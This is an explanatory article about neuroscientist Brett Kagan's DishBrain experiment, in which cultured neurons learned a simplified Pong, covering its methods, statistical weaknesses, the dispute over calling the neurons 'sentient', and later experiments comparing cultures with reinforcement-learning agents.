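# Brett Kagan, DishBrain and the ethics of synthetic biological intelligence

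## The DishBrain experiment: how cultured neurons were taught Pong

Brett Kagan is a neuroscientist and the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up that builds computing devices around living brain cells. His neuroscience PhD focused on stem cell therapy, and he did postdoctoral work in bioinformatics and regenerative medicine, according to Foresight Institute's *Brett J. Kagan*. The University of Melbourne's *Brett Joseph Kagan* lists him as an honorary fellow in biochemistry and pharmacology. The venture capital firm Blackbird, which backed Cortical Labs in 2019, names Hon Weng Chong, a medical doctor and the chief executive, and Andy Kitchen as founders in *Cortical Labs*, and includes Kagan in the founding team.

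Kagan is best known for the DishBrain experiment. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that neurons on an electrode chip improved at a simplified version of the arcade game Pong within minutes. The paper's title set off a dispute about the word "sentience". The neurons formed a neural culture, a layer of cells that researchers keep alive in a dish. The chip was a multielectrode array, whose electrodes both stimulate neurons and record their firing. A computer connected the culture and the array in a closed loop, so that the neurons' activity changed the stimulation they received next. Kagan's group uses the term synthetic biological intelligence (SBI) for goal-directed, adaptive behaviour that cultures produce when connected to a computer in this way.

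### Closed loops before DishBrain

Cultured cells had received structured and meaningful stimulation before DishBrain, although the study's press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, presented the experiment as the first case. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* describes a 2001 experiment in which Marom's group stimulated a culture repeatedly until it gave a chosen response, with the end of the stimulation as the only reward. Other groups gave cultures simulated bodies. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* recounts how Potter and colleagues connected a culture to a simulated animal, and how DeMarse and colleagues had one control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. Chao, Bakkum and Potter's *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) dealt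 with training such networks toward a set goal.

The work most similar to DishBrain may be *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment* (2012), in which Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues used rat hippocampal neurons to steer a virtual robot around obstacles. The robot did significantly better when the neurons received sensory feedback than when they received none, or when an empty chip replaced them.

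In *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) reviewed this history and judged the earlier evidence for goal-directed learning too fragile or too thinly documented to support a conclusion. They have a stake in that judgment, but DishBrain did add new evidence from hundreds of sessions with both mouse and human cells, compared with several kinds of control.

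A separate line of work had tested whether cultures can sort out their inputs. Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, fed rat neurons a mixture of signals and found that some cells came to respond to one hidden source and filter out the other, much as a guest at a party picks out one voice. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then interpreted this result using the theory that Kagan would use. In DishBrain, unlike in those experiments, the neurons' firing affected the input they received next.

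### How the loop works

The researchers took neurons from the cortex of mouse embryos and made human neurons from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary body cells reprogrammed so that they can become other tissue. Each chip held about 800,000 mouse cells or about a million human cells. The mouse cultures were ready for testing after about ten days and the human cultures after about eighty.

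Eight electrodes in a fixed sensory area signal the ball's position. The ball's vertical position relative to the paddle determines which electrode is active (place coding). The ball's distance determines how often that electrode pulses, from 4 times a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 times a second when it reaches the paddle's side (rate coding). The software counts spikes, the brief electrical discharges by which neurons signal, in two fixed motor regions. More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. The game updates every 10 milliseconds, and the delay between a spike and the stimulation that depends on it is about 5 milliseconds.

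What happens next depends on the paddle:

- After a hit, all eight electrodes deliver the same burst together, at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds and 75 mV. The game then carries on.
- After a miss, electrodes chosen at random pulse at random moments for four seconds, at 5 Hz and 150 mV. A pause of about four seconds follows, and the ball restarts in a random direction.

The neurons had settled on the chip at random and the motor regions were the same for every culture, so any useful link between ball and paddle had to form among the cells. Most cultures fire unevenly across a chip, which pushes the paddle to one edge, so the researchers scaled the activity of each motor region toward a common target of 20 Hz. This scaling was the only help the software provided, and the researchers used no trained decoder.

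A recording electrode can pick up a stimulation pulse, and the software can wrongly count it as a spike. The ball signal itself would then steer the paddle. During pilot work, Kagan and colleagues found that their first filter against this was failing. They replaced it with one that ignored all motor activity whenever the computer sent a stimulation command. The early failure is a good reason to care about the empty-chip controls described below.

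### Why noise after a miss should teach anything

Kagan's team could not train the cortical cells with rewards, as an animal trainer would. Kagan explained in the press release that the team had no direct access to dopamine systems or anything else that could serve as a real-time incentive. He turned instead to the free energy principle of Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London and a co-author of the 2022 paper.

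The principle holds that self-organising systems act and adapt so as to keep an upper bound on their surprise low. Surprise here is a number, not a feeling. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model assigns to o. Working out p(o) means adding up every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation, which is often too much to compute. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) explains that another quantity, variational free energy, can serve as a proxy in such cases:

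F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o)

In this formula, s stands for the hidden states, such as where the ball is. The term p(s|o) is the probability the model gives those states once o has arrived, and q(s) is the system's working estimate of that probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all states of q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s|o)], which measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). *Active inference* (2019) explains that this divergence cannot be less than zero, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

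With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. A certain outcome has surprise −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and one of eight equally likely outcomes has surprise −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The feedback for a hit and for a miss differs in roughly this way. After a miss, a pulse is equally likely to land on any of eight electrodes, so its location alone carries 3 bits. The burst after a hit is always the same, so it carries 0 bits for a model that has learned the pattern.

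Suppose the 3-bit pulse has arrived and has two possible hidden causes. Exact reasoning would give each a probability of 50%, but the system estimates 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits, so F is about 3.53 bits. Correcting the estimate can lower F only to 3 bits. To lower it further, the system must act to change its input. Active inference is the part of Friston's theory that treats action as a way to make sensations match predictions.

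In Pong, a hit leads to a regular burst and the ball continues on a regular path, whereas a miss leads to noise and a random restart. If a culture acts to keep its free energy low, its firing should therefore drift toward patterns that return the ball. This prediction doesn't assume that the culture wants to win. Likewise, "beliefs" in this theory are quantities that neural activity is supposed to encode. However, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that minimising free energy minimises an upper bound on surprise, which is not the same as minimising surprise.

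### The main test

The main comparison covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. Nine mouse cultures played 101 of them and eleven human cultures played 138. The other sessions were controls. In 80, the chip held culture medium but no cells. In 42, living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation. In the remaining 38, random noise moved a paddle in a simulation. The main measure was rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes and in the remaining fifteen.

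Rallies lengthened over time for the neural cultures but not for any control group, including chips carrying kidney cells, which are not electrically active. By the later period, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than every control group. Extra paddle movement does not explain this, because the noise-driven paddle moved the most and played no better than the other controls.

Human cultures initially played worse than empty chips and random noise. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this early play reflected either poor control of the paddle or exploration. Either way, part of the cultures' improvement was recovery from a poor start, but not all of it, since they ended up playing better than the controls.

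*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison with AI agents, reports how well the cultures played on average across a somewhat larger set of DishBrain sessions (174 human and 110 mouse).

| | Minutes 0–5 | Minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally, human cultures | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Hits per rally, mouse cultures | 0.72 | 0.85 |
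| Rallies with no hit, human cultures | 54.4% | 49.3% |
| Rallies with no hit, mouse cultures | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| Rallies of three or more hits, human cultures | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Rallies of three or more hits, mouse cultures | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The cultures played only modestly well. After practice they still missed the opening ball about half the time, and human cultures gained one extra hit in every five rallies. Most of the change was in the longer rallies. The evidence for fewer opening misses is weaker. In the 2022 data, mouse cultures in the later period did not miss significantly fewer opening balls than chips with no cells. A session contained about 69 rallies, and each miss was followed by about eight seconds of noise and pause, so the cultures spent about nine of their twenty minutes not playing.

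The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. For the human cultures, the paper reports t = 10.44 and p = 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹, which matches a paired test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. But those sessions came from only eleven cultures, about a dozen each, and a culture that plays well in one session will probably play well in the next. The effect may well be real, but the uncertainty around it is much larger than that p-value implies. The researchers also did not randomise the experiments or blind themselves to the conditions while running them, reasoning that the controlled environment left no room for experimenter bias. They did blind the conditions where possible before the final analysis, and they deposited their data publicly.

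### Taking the feedback away

If the theory is right, improvement should depend on what follows a miss. A second experiment of 486 sessions compared three conditions. In the stimulus condition, the cultures received the feedback described above. In the silent condition, a miss switched off all stimulation for the same length of time before the ball restarted in a random direction, and hits no longer triggered a burst. In the no-feedback condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. The electrodes still signalled the ball's position, and the software still counted hits and misses, but these affected only the score.

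The researchers measured each session against the same culture's unstimulated activity. Only cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly from the early to the late period. In the late period, they also had longer rallies than cultures in the silent condition, which in turn did better than those with no feedback. So information about the ball was not enough without some consequence of the cultures' own activity.

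That ordering fits the free energy account, since the cultures later played better when the result of a miss was more unpredictable. A miss led to noise and a random restart in the stimulus condition, only a random restart in the silent condition, and nothing unpredictable in the no-feedback condition.

Kagan and colleagues then looked for signs of surprise inside the cultures, and here the fit is poorer. They used the entropy of the neurons' firing to represent average surprise. For a spike with probability p in a 100-millisecond window, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is zero when firing is certain or absent and reaches 1 bit when a spike is as likely as not. As the team had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random stimulation that followed a miss. The rise is weak evidence, though, because strong random pulses would make firing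 less orderly under almost any theory of neurons.

Silence produced less learning than random stimulation, even though entropy, adjusted for the number of spikes, was higher after silence. If this measure tracked the surprise that is supposed to drive learning, silence should have produced more learning. Some of the discrepancy could be arithmetic, because dividing entropy by a spike count gives a higher score when neurons fire less. The ratio of entropy to p, the probability of a spike, is about 4.7 when p is 0.1 and about 8.1 when p is 0.01. That would reconcile this result with the theory, but it would also make the measure less useful as a test of the theory. Kagan and colleagues note that the culture's internal entropy need not mirror the entropy of its input, and they call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

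### Other explanations for the improvement

Ordinary plasticity might also explain the result. Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, while homeostatic plasticity keeps overall activity within bounds. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular burst after a hit could stabilise the connections active at that moment, and that the noise after a miss could break up the connections that had led to it. They offer this as a possible mechanism underlying the free energy account, not an alternative to it. A sceptic can reply that the free energy account adds little if plasticity explains the result.

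Before DishBrain, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017) had also published a more specific proposal, *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, which used simulated neurons to show how a network can learn to shut off stimulation without predicting anything. The simulation relies on a timing rule, explained in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, that strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the sending neuron fires just after. If an output neuron's firing ends the stimulation of an input neuron, the input neuron has fired before the output neuron and does not fire again after it, so the connection strengthens. If the output neuron's firing starts the stimulation instead, the input neuron fires after the output neuron and the connection weakens.

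Avoidance of stimulation fits the stimulus condition quite well, because a miss there starts four seconds of strong pulses, but it does not seem to explain all the data. In the silent condition a miss ends stimulation, so a network that learned only to avoid stimulation should have drifted toward missing. Instead, the silent cultures outplayed those with no feedback.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, a later study in the same tradition, acknowledges the complaint that the free energy principle is irrefutable because it can describe any biological data. It responds by deriving a specific prediction for a specific system and testing it. DishBrain partly did this, since equal improvement without feedback would have been hard to explain by active inference. But its predictions concerned only the direction of change, and several theories of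 plasticity share them.

The improvement was also short-lived, so "learned Pong" describes a change over minutes rather than a lasting skill. Over three days of testing, Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one session to the next, and the cultures appeared to relearn the task each time. The researchers consider this unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory.

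The largest gap is in the design of the feedback, because the signals for a hit and a miss differed in voltage, frequency, duration and the number of electrodes active at once, as well as in predictability. Equally strong and long but regular stimulation after a miss would have isolated the effect of unpredictability. Removing the feedback also changed the total amount of stimulation. Kagan and colleagues concede that the statistics of stimulation differed between their control experiments and call their conclusions about the closed loop tentative for that reason. They propose further tests that would lengthen the delay between the neurons' firing and its effect on the game, or deliver stimulation that has no connection to the game.

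## The dispute over calling the neurons sentient

Kagan and colleagues used the word "sentience" in the title of their 2022 paper but not in its abstract or keywords. In the introduction, they propose that the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They are more confident in the conclusion, where they write that a single layer of cortical neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game-world.

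They also set two requirements for sentient behaviour that go beyond the definition. The system must learn how the world affects its internal states and how its internal states affect the world. It must also infer from its input when to take an action and what that action will do. Neither the definition nor the requirements mention feeling.

Most people who write about sentience use the word to mean feeling. The 2023 article *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* defines sentience as having conscious experiences, "including genuine feelings of pleasure or pain". Philosophers call having experiences phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be a system that has them. Ethicists often use "sentience" more narrowly, for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.

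Kagan had drawn the distinction himself in a 2022 commentary for a bioethics journal. According to *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), he and his co-authors separated the ability to respond to stimuli from phenomenal consciousness, citing patients with blindsight. These patients have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often locate objects there. The example is a good reason to separate the two concepts, but most readers would say these patients lack the feeling of seeing, so it is a poor reason to call the ability to respond to stimuli "sentience".

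### How the result reached the public

*Neuron* published the paper online on 12 October 2022. The headline of the press release was about brain cells learning to play Pong, and much of the coverage had the same focus. Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, a reprint of an article first published the same day, does not mention sentience. In it Kagan said that the neurons were very different from an actual brain and showed no signs of consciousness. He did say they showed basic signs of intelligence, which he defined as the ability to collate information and apply it in adaptive behaviour. He had therefore denied that the neurons showed signs of consciousness months before his critics published their letter, and this timing supports his later account of what he had meant.

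Cortical Labs' marketing was less restrained. New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, an interview that seems to date from 2023, quotes the company as saying that its neurons "grow, learn and adapt as we do" and show "more intuition, insight and creativity" than the building blocks of conventional AI. The reporter also thought the company had "clearly leaned in to the whole sentience idea" in some of its advertising. The same article defines sentience as the ability to experience sensations or feelings, but applies the word to the neurons' apparent preference for predictable stimulation.

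Neuroscientists outside the project often liked the experiment more than the way it was described. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh, who declared no conflict of interest, called the work robust and "super cool" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She said the results were no surprise, because networks of neurons in the brain learn this way too. She described the cultures' behavior as simple circuit responses and told readers not to worry about science-fiction intelligence in a dish.

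The neurologist Steven Novella was harsher in *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), a post on the New England Skeptical Society's blog. He accepted that the network had learned, in the sense that its connections changed to produce the desired response more often, and compared it to a simple AI algorithm. But he rejected "sentience", writing that "at no point is this flat network of neurons thinking or feeling anything". He also thought "embodied" was a stretch.

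Novella also denied that the neurons were playing Pong. To him the game was a metaphor, one of perhaps hundreds of ways to picture the same inputs and outputs. He was only half right, because the simulated ball and paddle determined which pulses the neurons received next, which made the game part of the experiment. His objection is stronger against the suggestion that the neurons knew they were in a game or wanted to win it. Steve Potter, whose group had reported goal-directed learning in rat neurons in 2008, thought Pong was good publicity. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, he called the choice "a brilliant decision" because people interested in AI are keen on anything that can play the game.

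### The letter in *Neuron* and the reply

In March 2023, *Neuron* published a critical letter with thirty authors, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues wrote that the study had set off a wave of positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists. They argued that the negative reaction was legitimate and singled out the claim that the cultures display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Fuat Balci is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order. According to the letter's declaration of interests, Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote it, and the other 28 commented on the draft and signed it.

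Kagan, Razi and colleagues responded in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), which all ten DishBrain authors signed. They said the letter could be called polemical and accused it of fallacies, but also said they appreciated its core concerns. Their reply addresses five complaints.

The reply calls the charge of unsupported terms inaccurate. It says the use of "sentience" was meant to be "deflationary", in line with other work on the free energy principle, which also gives technical meanings to "surprise" and "beliefs". It adds that philosophers of predictive processing use "sentience" in a similar way, that other researchers had found the definition useful, and that scholars had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence.

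The comparison with "surprise" is weaker than it looks because surprise has a formula, whereas the 2022 definition of sentience is a phrase with no quantity to measure and no threshold to pass. The related literature does not clearly separate sentience from consciousness either. For their technical vocabulary, Kagan and colleagues cite *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, a 2020 paper by Friston, Wiese and Hobson, and they mention that work of this kind supports projects to test theories of consciousness. Readers could therefore reasonably think that "sentience" had something to do with consciousness.

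**Overselling.** The authors deny that they wanted to create a media buzz. They say they made no claims about treatments or cures and briefed experienced science reporters. They add that a preprint had been public since 2021 and that most comments on it were supportive. Those comments led them to add a clear definition of sentience, which the preprint lacked, to the peer-reviewed version.

They also report that less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, according to a sentiment analysis, but the reply does not describe the sample or the method. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not answer the letter, which had already acknowledged the positive media coverage and was about scientists' reactions. Sentiment is also the wrong measure, because the response of someone delighted to hear that scientists had made a feeling brain in a dish would count as positive.

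Kagan and colleagues concede that their introduction left out earlier work the critics had identified, and they blame space limits. The omission mattered because the press release presented the experiment as a first. Even Novella, who was trying to correct the hype, told his readers that the team was the first to close the loop between stimulus and response in a dish, though several groups had done so years earlier.

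The authors say better versions of the technology could offer an alternative to some behavioural research on animals, but they deny ever implying that it could replace animal research completely. This is consistent with the 2022 paper's introduction, which proposes drug screening and basic neuroscience as uses and makes no claim about ending animal experiments.

Both sides agree that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate. As evidence of good faith, Kagan and his colleagues cite their work with independent ethicists, including the 2022 commentary that separates sentience from consciousness. Kagan is the commentary's first author, so it shows that he took the problem seriously before the letter appeared, but it is not an outside endorsement of his vocabulary.

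The reply's main practical proposal was that papers should include glossaries and journals should allow them. It also called for the field to agree on standard definitions in the longer term.

### Would a Pong program be sentient?

The definition may also apply to software. A program that learns Pong by trial and error receives the ball's position as numbers, adjusts its internal settings after hits and misses, and moves the paddle differently as a result. The cultures received the ball's position as electrical pulses from a computer. If those pulses count as sensory impressions, the numbers seem to count too, and the program then meets the definition.

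It may meet the two further requirements too. Some programs predict what each movement of the paddle will do and choose between movements on that basis. Simpler ones only learn which movements tend to succeed, and arguably infer nothing. But the same doubt applies to the cultures. Kagan and colleagues write that the neurons model their environment "implicitly", which is an interpretation of their improved play, not a direct observation. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Takuya Isomura, who had used the free energy principle to study cultured neurons, said it was not yet clear whether the neurons were acting to create a predictable environment or responding to some other aspect of the signals.

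The 2022 definition of sentience is not restricted to living things. A defender could still argue that a program does not qualify, because the free energy principle, as the reply describes it, is about living things that organise themselves. But adding that restriction would make being alive part of what sentience means, and the experiment would then have shown nothing about sentience beyond the fact that living cells can learn.

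The other option is to accept that the program is sentient in the technical sense. That is consistent, but "exhibit sentience" in the paper's title would then mean adapting to sensory input, which adds almost nothing to "learn", the verb just before it. The phrase would add a great deal if it meant feeling, but the experiment did not test for that.

Rouleau and Levin (2023) side with Kagan in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. They cite the letter by Balci and colleagues as an example of gatekeeping, in which scientists refuse to apply words like "intelligence" outside animal bodies even when researchers have given those words measurable definitions. They point out that few people object when engineers say software has learned something, while biologists call similar changes in a slime mould mere adaptation.

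This is a fair argument for "learning" and perhaps for "intelligence". It is much weaker for "sentience", because people who say that software learns do not usually conclude that it is sentient. Rouleau and Levin also define sentience as "the capacity for subjective experience" and hold that nobody can measure it directly. Although they defend Kagan's vocabulary, he says he did not intend this meaning of "sentience", its most disputed word.

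The confusion spread beyond specialists. On 28 October 2022, sixteen days after the definition appeared in *Neuron*, the philosopher Daniel Burkett published *Sentience and the Morality of Lab-Grown Brains*, an article on the ethics of the experiment. Burkett (2022) told readers that the researchers claimed to have grown the first "sentient" lab-grown brain. He concluded that DishBrain could not feel pleasure or pain and was not self-aware, likened it to a computer or a slot machine, and presented this as a correction of its creators. Kagan would have agreed with the conclusion, and Burkett spent much of the article refuting a claim that is not part of the *Neuron* paper's definition.

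Burkett could have read the introduction more carefully, and scientists often give ordinary words technical meanings, as physicists do with the "colour" of quarks. But readers know that quarks aren't literally coloured, whereas they might already be wondering whether human neurons are sentient in the ordinary sense. That is a real possibility, and it bears on how researchers may treat the cells. A definition inside the paper does little to help the many people who see only its title. The paper would have lost very little by leaving the word out of the title.

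### The call for a shared vocabulary

Kagan then tried to settle the terms collectively. In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to help write a guide covering both silicon systems, such as large language models, and biological ones, such as brain organoids (small three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells). They had changed their minds about glossaries, and now argued that including one in every paper would place an "onerous burden" on readers, especially non-experts.

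The call's seventeen authors include Levin, two of Kagan's co-authors on the DishBrain paper (Anjali Bhat and Adeel Razi), the organoid researchers Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova, and the bioethicists Christopher Gyngell and Tamra Lysaght. None of the thirty people who wrote the *Neuron* letter signed the call. In an earlier version of the article, Kagan and colleagues declare that Kagan and Michael Mahlis work for Cortical Labs and that Kagan owns shares in the company.

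Their main idea is to separate a word's empirical use, which refers to something researchers can measure, from its "nominally qualitative" use, which refers to a subjective perspective. "Learning" can be empirical, because researchers can track changes in behaviour over time. "Phenomenal consciousness" is usually qualitative, because nobody has a robust measure of it. Under their scheme, authors should state which use they intend when a word has both. The article does not apply the scheme to "sentience", but it fits well, since the 2022 definition would be an empirical use and the ordinary meaning a qualitative one. The scheme would still depend on authors flagging the difference where people will see it.

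The group proposed agreeing on definitions through a modified Delphi method, which polls experts in repeated rounds. A language model such as GPT-4 Turbo would first survey existing definitions. Participants would then answer open-ended questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until they reached a suitable level of agreement. A weighted majority vote would settle any terms still in dispute. Kagan and colleagues do not explain how they would weight the votes.

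They describe the language model as a starting point "unbiased by any single human perspective". That may be true, but a model trained on the existing literature will tend to reproduce its most common usage. Recruitment is probably a bigger problem. Volunteers were to register on Cortical Labs' website, a poor place to find the company's critics, and a consensus without them would not settle the dispute that led to the project.

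The project does not appear to have published a guide. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review from October 2025, still found a "babel of terms" for combinations of living tissue and machines.

### What Kagan has said since

In the 2023 interview with New Atlas, Kagan said that the cultures "don't show any markers of consciousness", only markers of structural organisation that one might call intelligence. He thought it very unlikely that such systems would become conscious, and said he wanted to build something that used neurons' abilities without "the conscious, emotional aspect". He complained that the technology was almost impossible to discuss because nobody could agree on what the words meant.

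His example of a failed marker was criticality, a state of activity on the boundary between order and chaos that some researchers had proposed as a sign of consciousness. Kagan's team found that cultures showed it strongly when placed in the Pong environment, and he concluded that criticality reflects a complex system receiving structured information and has no special link to experience. He may be right, but anyone who rejects the marker because a dish of neurons displays it has already assumed that the dish is not conscious, and cannot then use the absence of markers as evidence for that assumption. Kagan said in the same interview that researchers first need to find markers they can work with. Until they do, "no markers of consciousness" mostly means that there is no accepted test.

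More recently, Kagan has tended to talk about intelligence rather than sentience. In a March 2026 interview with Melbourne's National Communication Museum, which had put living neurons on display, he describes the neurons as learning, adapting and solving simple problems, without using the words "sentience" or "consciousness" (Widdicombe, Kagan and Leung, *Discussing Actual Intelligence with Dr Brett Kagan and Jenn Leung*, 2026). He also says that the systems are not necessarily "creative" in the human sense, a more modest claim than those in the company's earlier advertising.

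Kagan has also moved closer to Novella's view of the game. In a May 2026 video interview, *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games*, he said that the cells looked as if they were playing Pong from "our perspective", not from their own.

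## From Pong to a commercial computer: later experiments and the case against silicon

Kagan's claim that criticality had failed as a marker of consciousness is based on a later study of the DishBrain cultures. In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) compared how activity spreads through a culture during play and at rest.

Neurons activate one another in cascades, which researchers call avalanches. A cascade dies out if each active neuron triggers fewer than one other on average, and grows until much of the network is firing if each triggers more than one. A network is critical when this average, called the branching ratio, is exactly one. At rest the cultures had a ratio of 0.914, so without outside input, 100 active neurons would fall to about 41 after ten steps of 50 milliseconds. During normal play the ratio was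 0.956, and the number would fall to about 64.

Another measure, the deviation from criticality, uses the size and duration of the avalanches. In a critical network, both follow power laws. If τ is the exponent for size and α the exponent for duration, the average size of an avalanche should grow with its duration D as D^β, where β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). When α is 2 and τ is 1.5, for example, β is 2, and an avalanche that lasts twice as long is four times as large on average. The deviation is the gap between this predicted β and the β that best fits the recordings, so it is zero in a critical network.

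The team took both measures in 209 sessions at rest, when the neurons moved the paddle but received no input, and in 327 sessions of play. The play sessions used the 2022 experiment's three conditions, in which a miss led to noise, silence or no change.

| Condition | Branching ratio | Deviation from criticality | Hits per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.914 | 2.010 | 0.749 |
| Stimulus | 0.956 | 0.311 | 0.898 |
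| Silent | 0.970 | 0.217 | 0.868 |
| No feedback | 0.960 | 0.414 | 0.787 |

Cultures moved closer to criticality in every form of play, but without feedback they did not play significantly better than at rest (p = 0.085), so criticality alone is not evidence of learning. The silent condition came closest to criticality, yet the stimulus condition had the most hits per miss. In the study's main set of sessions, the strongest correlation between a criticality measure and performance was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance.

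Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that structured information pushes a network toward criticality and that learning also requires feedback. Their evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. None of their conditions delivered only unstructured stimulation, so electrical pulses of any kind might have moved the cultures toward criticality.

### How fast the cultures learn compared with AI programs

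Kagan's group also compared the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network tries actions and is adjusted according to the resulting rewards. The group presented an early version of the comparison at a 2022 workshop and a longer one in the 2024 preprint, the source of the Pong scores above. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, which adds an analysis of how connectivity changes during play.

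The comparison used three algorithms. DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring, while A2C and PPO adjust the probability of choosing each action. In the preprint, Khajehnejad and colleagues gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture played in a session, and repeated the training from 150 random starting points. They tested three kinds of input: a 40 × 40 pixel image of the game, the coordinates of the ball and paddle, and the ball's position alone, in a format similar to the one the cultures received.

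In the last fifteen minutes, the cultures had longer average rallies than all three algorithms with every type of input. Only the cultures' rallies lengthened significantly. However, when the algorithms received only the ball's position, A2C finished with a larger share of long rallies than the human cultures. The human cultures had the largest relative improvement, but their poor start made that easier.

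With more practice, all three programs learned the game well. The researchers gave them 11,000 rallies, which would take a culture at least 53 hours at its usual pace. There is no evidence that a culture would improve as much in that time, since DishBrain cultures seemed to relearn the task in each session. The result therefore applies only to sample efficiency (how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience) over the first 70 rallies.

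The choice of algorithms also affects the comparison. Khajehnejad and colleagues call the three they used state of the art, but all date from 2017 or earlier. The researchers acknowledge that others propose model-based methods, which learn to predict the game, as a way to learn from fewer examples. The programs also started with random connections, whereas living neurons have learning mechanisms that evolution shaped. Kagan could reasonably reply that this advantage is the reason to use neurons.

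### The search for better stimulation settings

Researchers have mostly chosen stimulation settings for neural cultures by rule of thumb. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (May 2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe reported a systematic search of these settings. They had cultures steer an agent toward food on a 6 × 6 grid. A simulated odour sensor gave −1 if the smell was strongest to the left, 0 if strongest ahead, and +1 if strongest to the right or behind.

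The computer converted the reading into a pulse rate and delivered it to all the input electrodes at once. With a range of 4 to 40 Hz, for example, the three readings became 4, 22 and 40 Hz. Three other regions of the chip stood for turning left, moving forward and turning right, and the region with the most activity relative to its baseline determined the move. In the final layout the input region was equally far from all three, so the culture had to respond to different pulse rates with activity in different regions. The computer delivered regular bursts after a rewarded move, such as one that reached the food or a stronger smell, and random pulses after any other move.

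The researchers varied the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two aspects of the stimulation's timing. This produced 1,296 combinations, which they tested on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. They narrowed the combinations to 64 and then to 12 that consistently beat the baselines.

With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN agent in a single run of 150 moves. They scored 1.25 times as much when the researchers split the moves into five runs with two-minute rests. These scores were 3.6 and 5.6 times as high as those of a baseline that replayed the cultures' spontaneous activity.

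#### Does the search count as experience?

The five short runs and their rests take roughly half an hour, so the search used several thousand times as much play as the learning it revealed. Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to leave the search out of the comparison, because the settings stayed fixed during each trial and any improvement within a trial had to come from the neurons. They also tuned the DQN agent over about 9,500 settings. They report that learning recurred when they applied the best settings to different cultures, which would mean a laboratory needs to do the search only once. They leave open how far the settings transfer. If every new task needs its own search, the cultures' apparent data efficiency mostly disappears.

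A subtler problem is that the same cultures played repeated trials, with two-minute breaks between them. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from earlier trials.

The comparison also put DQN at a disadvantage, because it could learn from each experience only once, whereas the standard version stores its experiences and reuses them. It still matched the cultures after at least four times as many runs, and with up to 1,000 runs it reached about 75% of the maximum score. Zhou and colleagues left out simpler methods, which they considered too crude to capture complex learning. But the task has only three readings and three moves, so a program that keeps a table of nine values would probably learn it faster than either DQN or the cultures.

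#### Did the neurons do the learning?

The team measured how often a culture made the move that matched the sensor reading, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. For the top 1% of results, the figure was 39% in the first and fourth runs and 53% in the fifth. Chips without cells stayed at about 10% or below, so the electronics alone did not solve the task. When the researchers reassigned the output regions to different moves, the upward trend disappeared on average. Swapping only left and right preserved about two-thirds of the trend, which suggests that the cultures mainly learned when to move forward.

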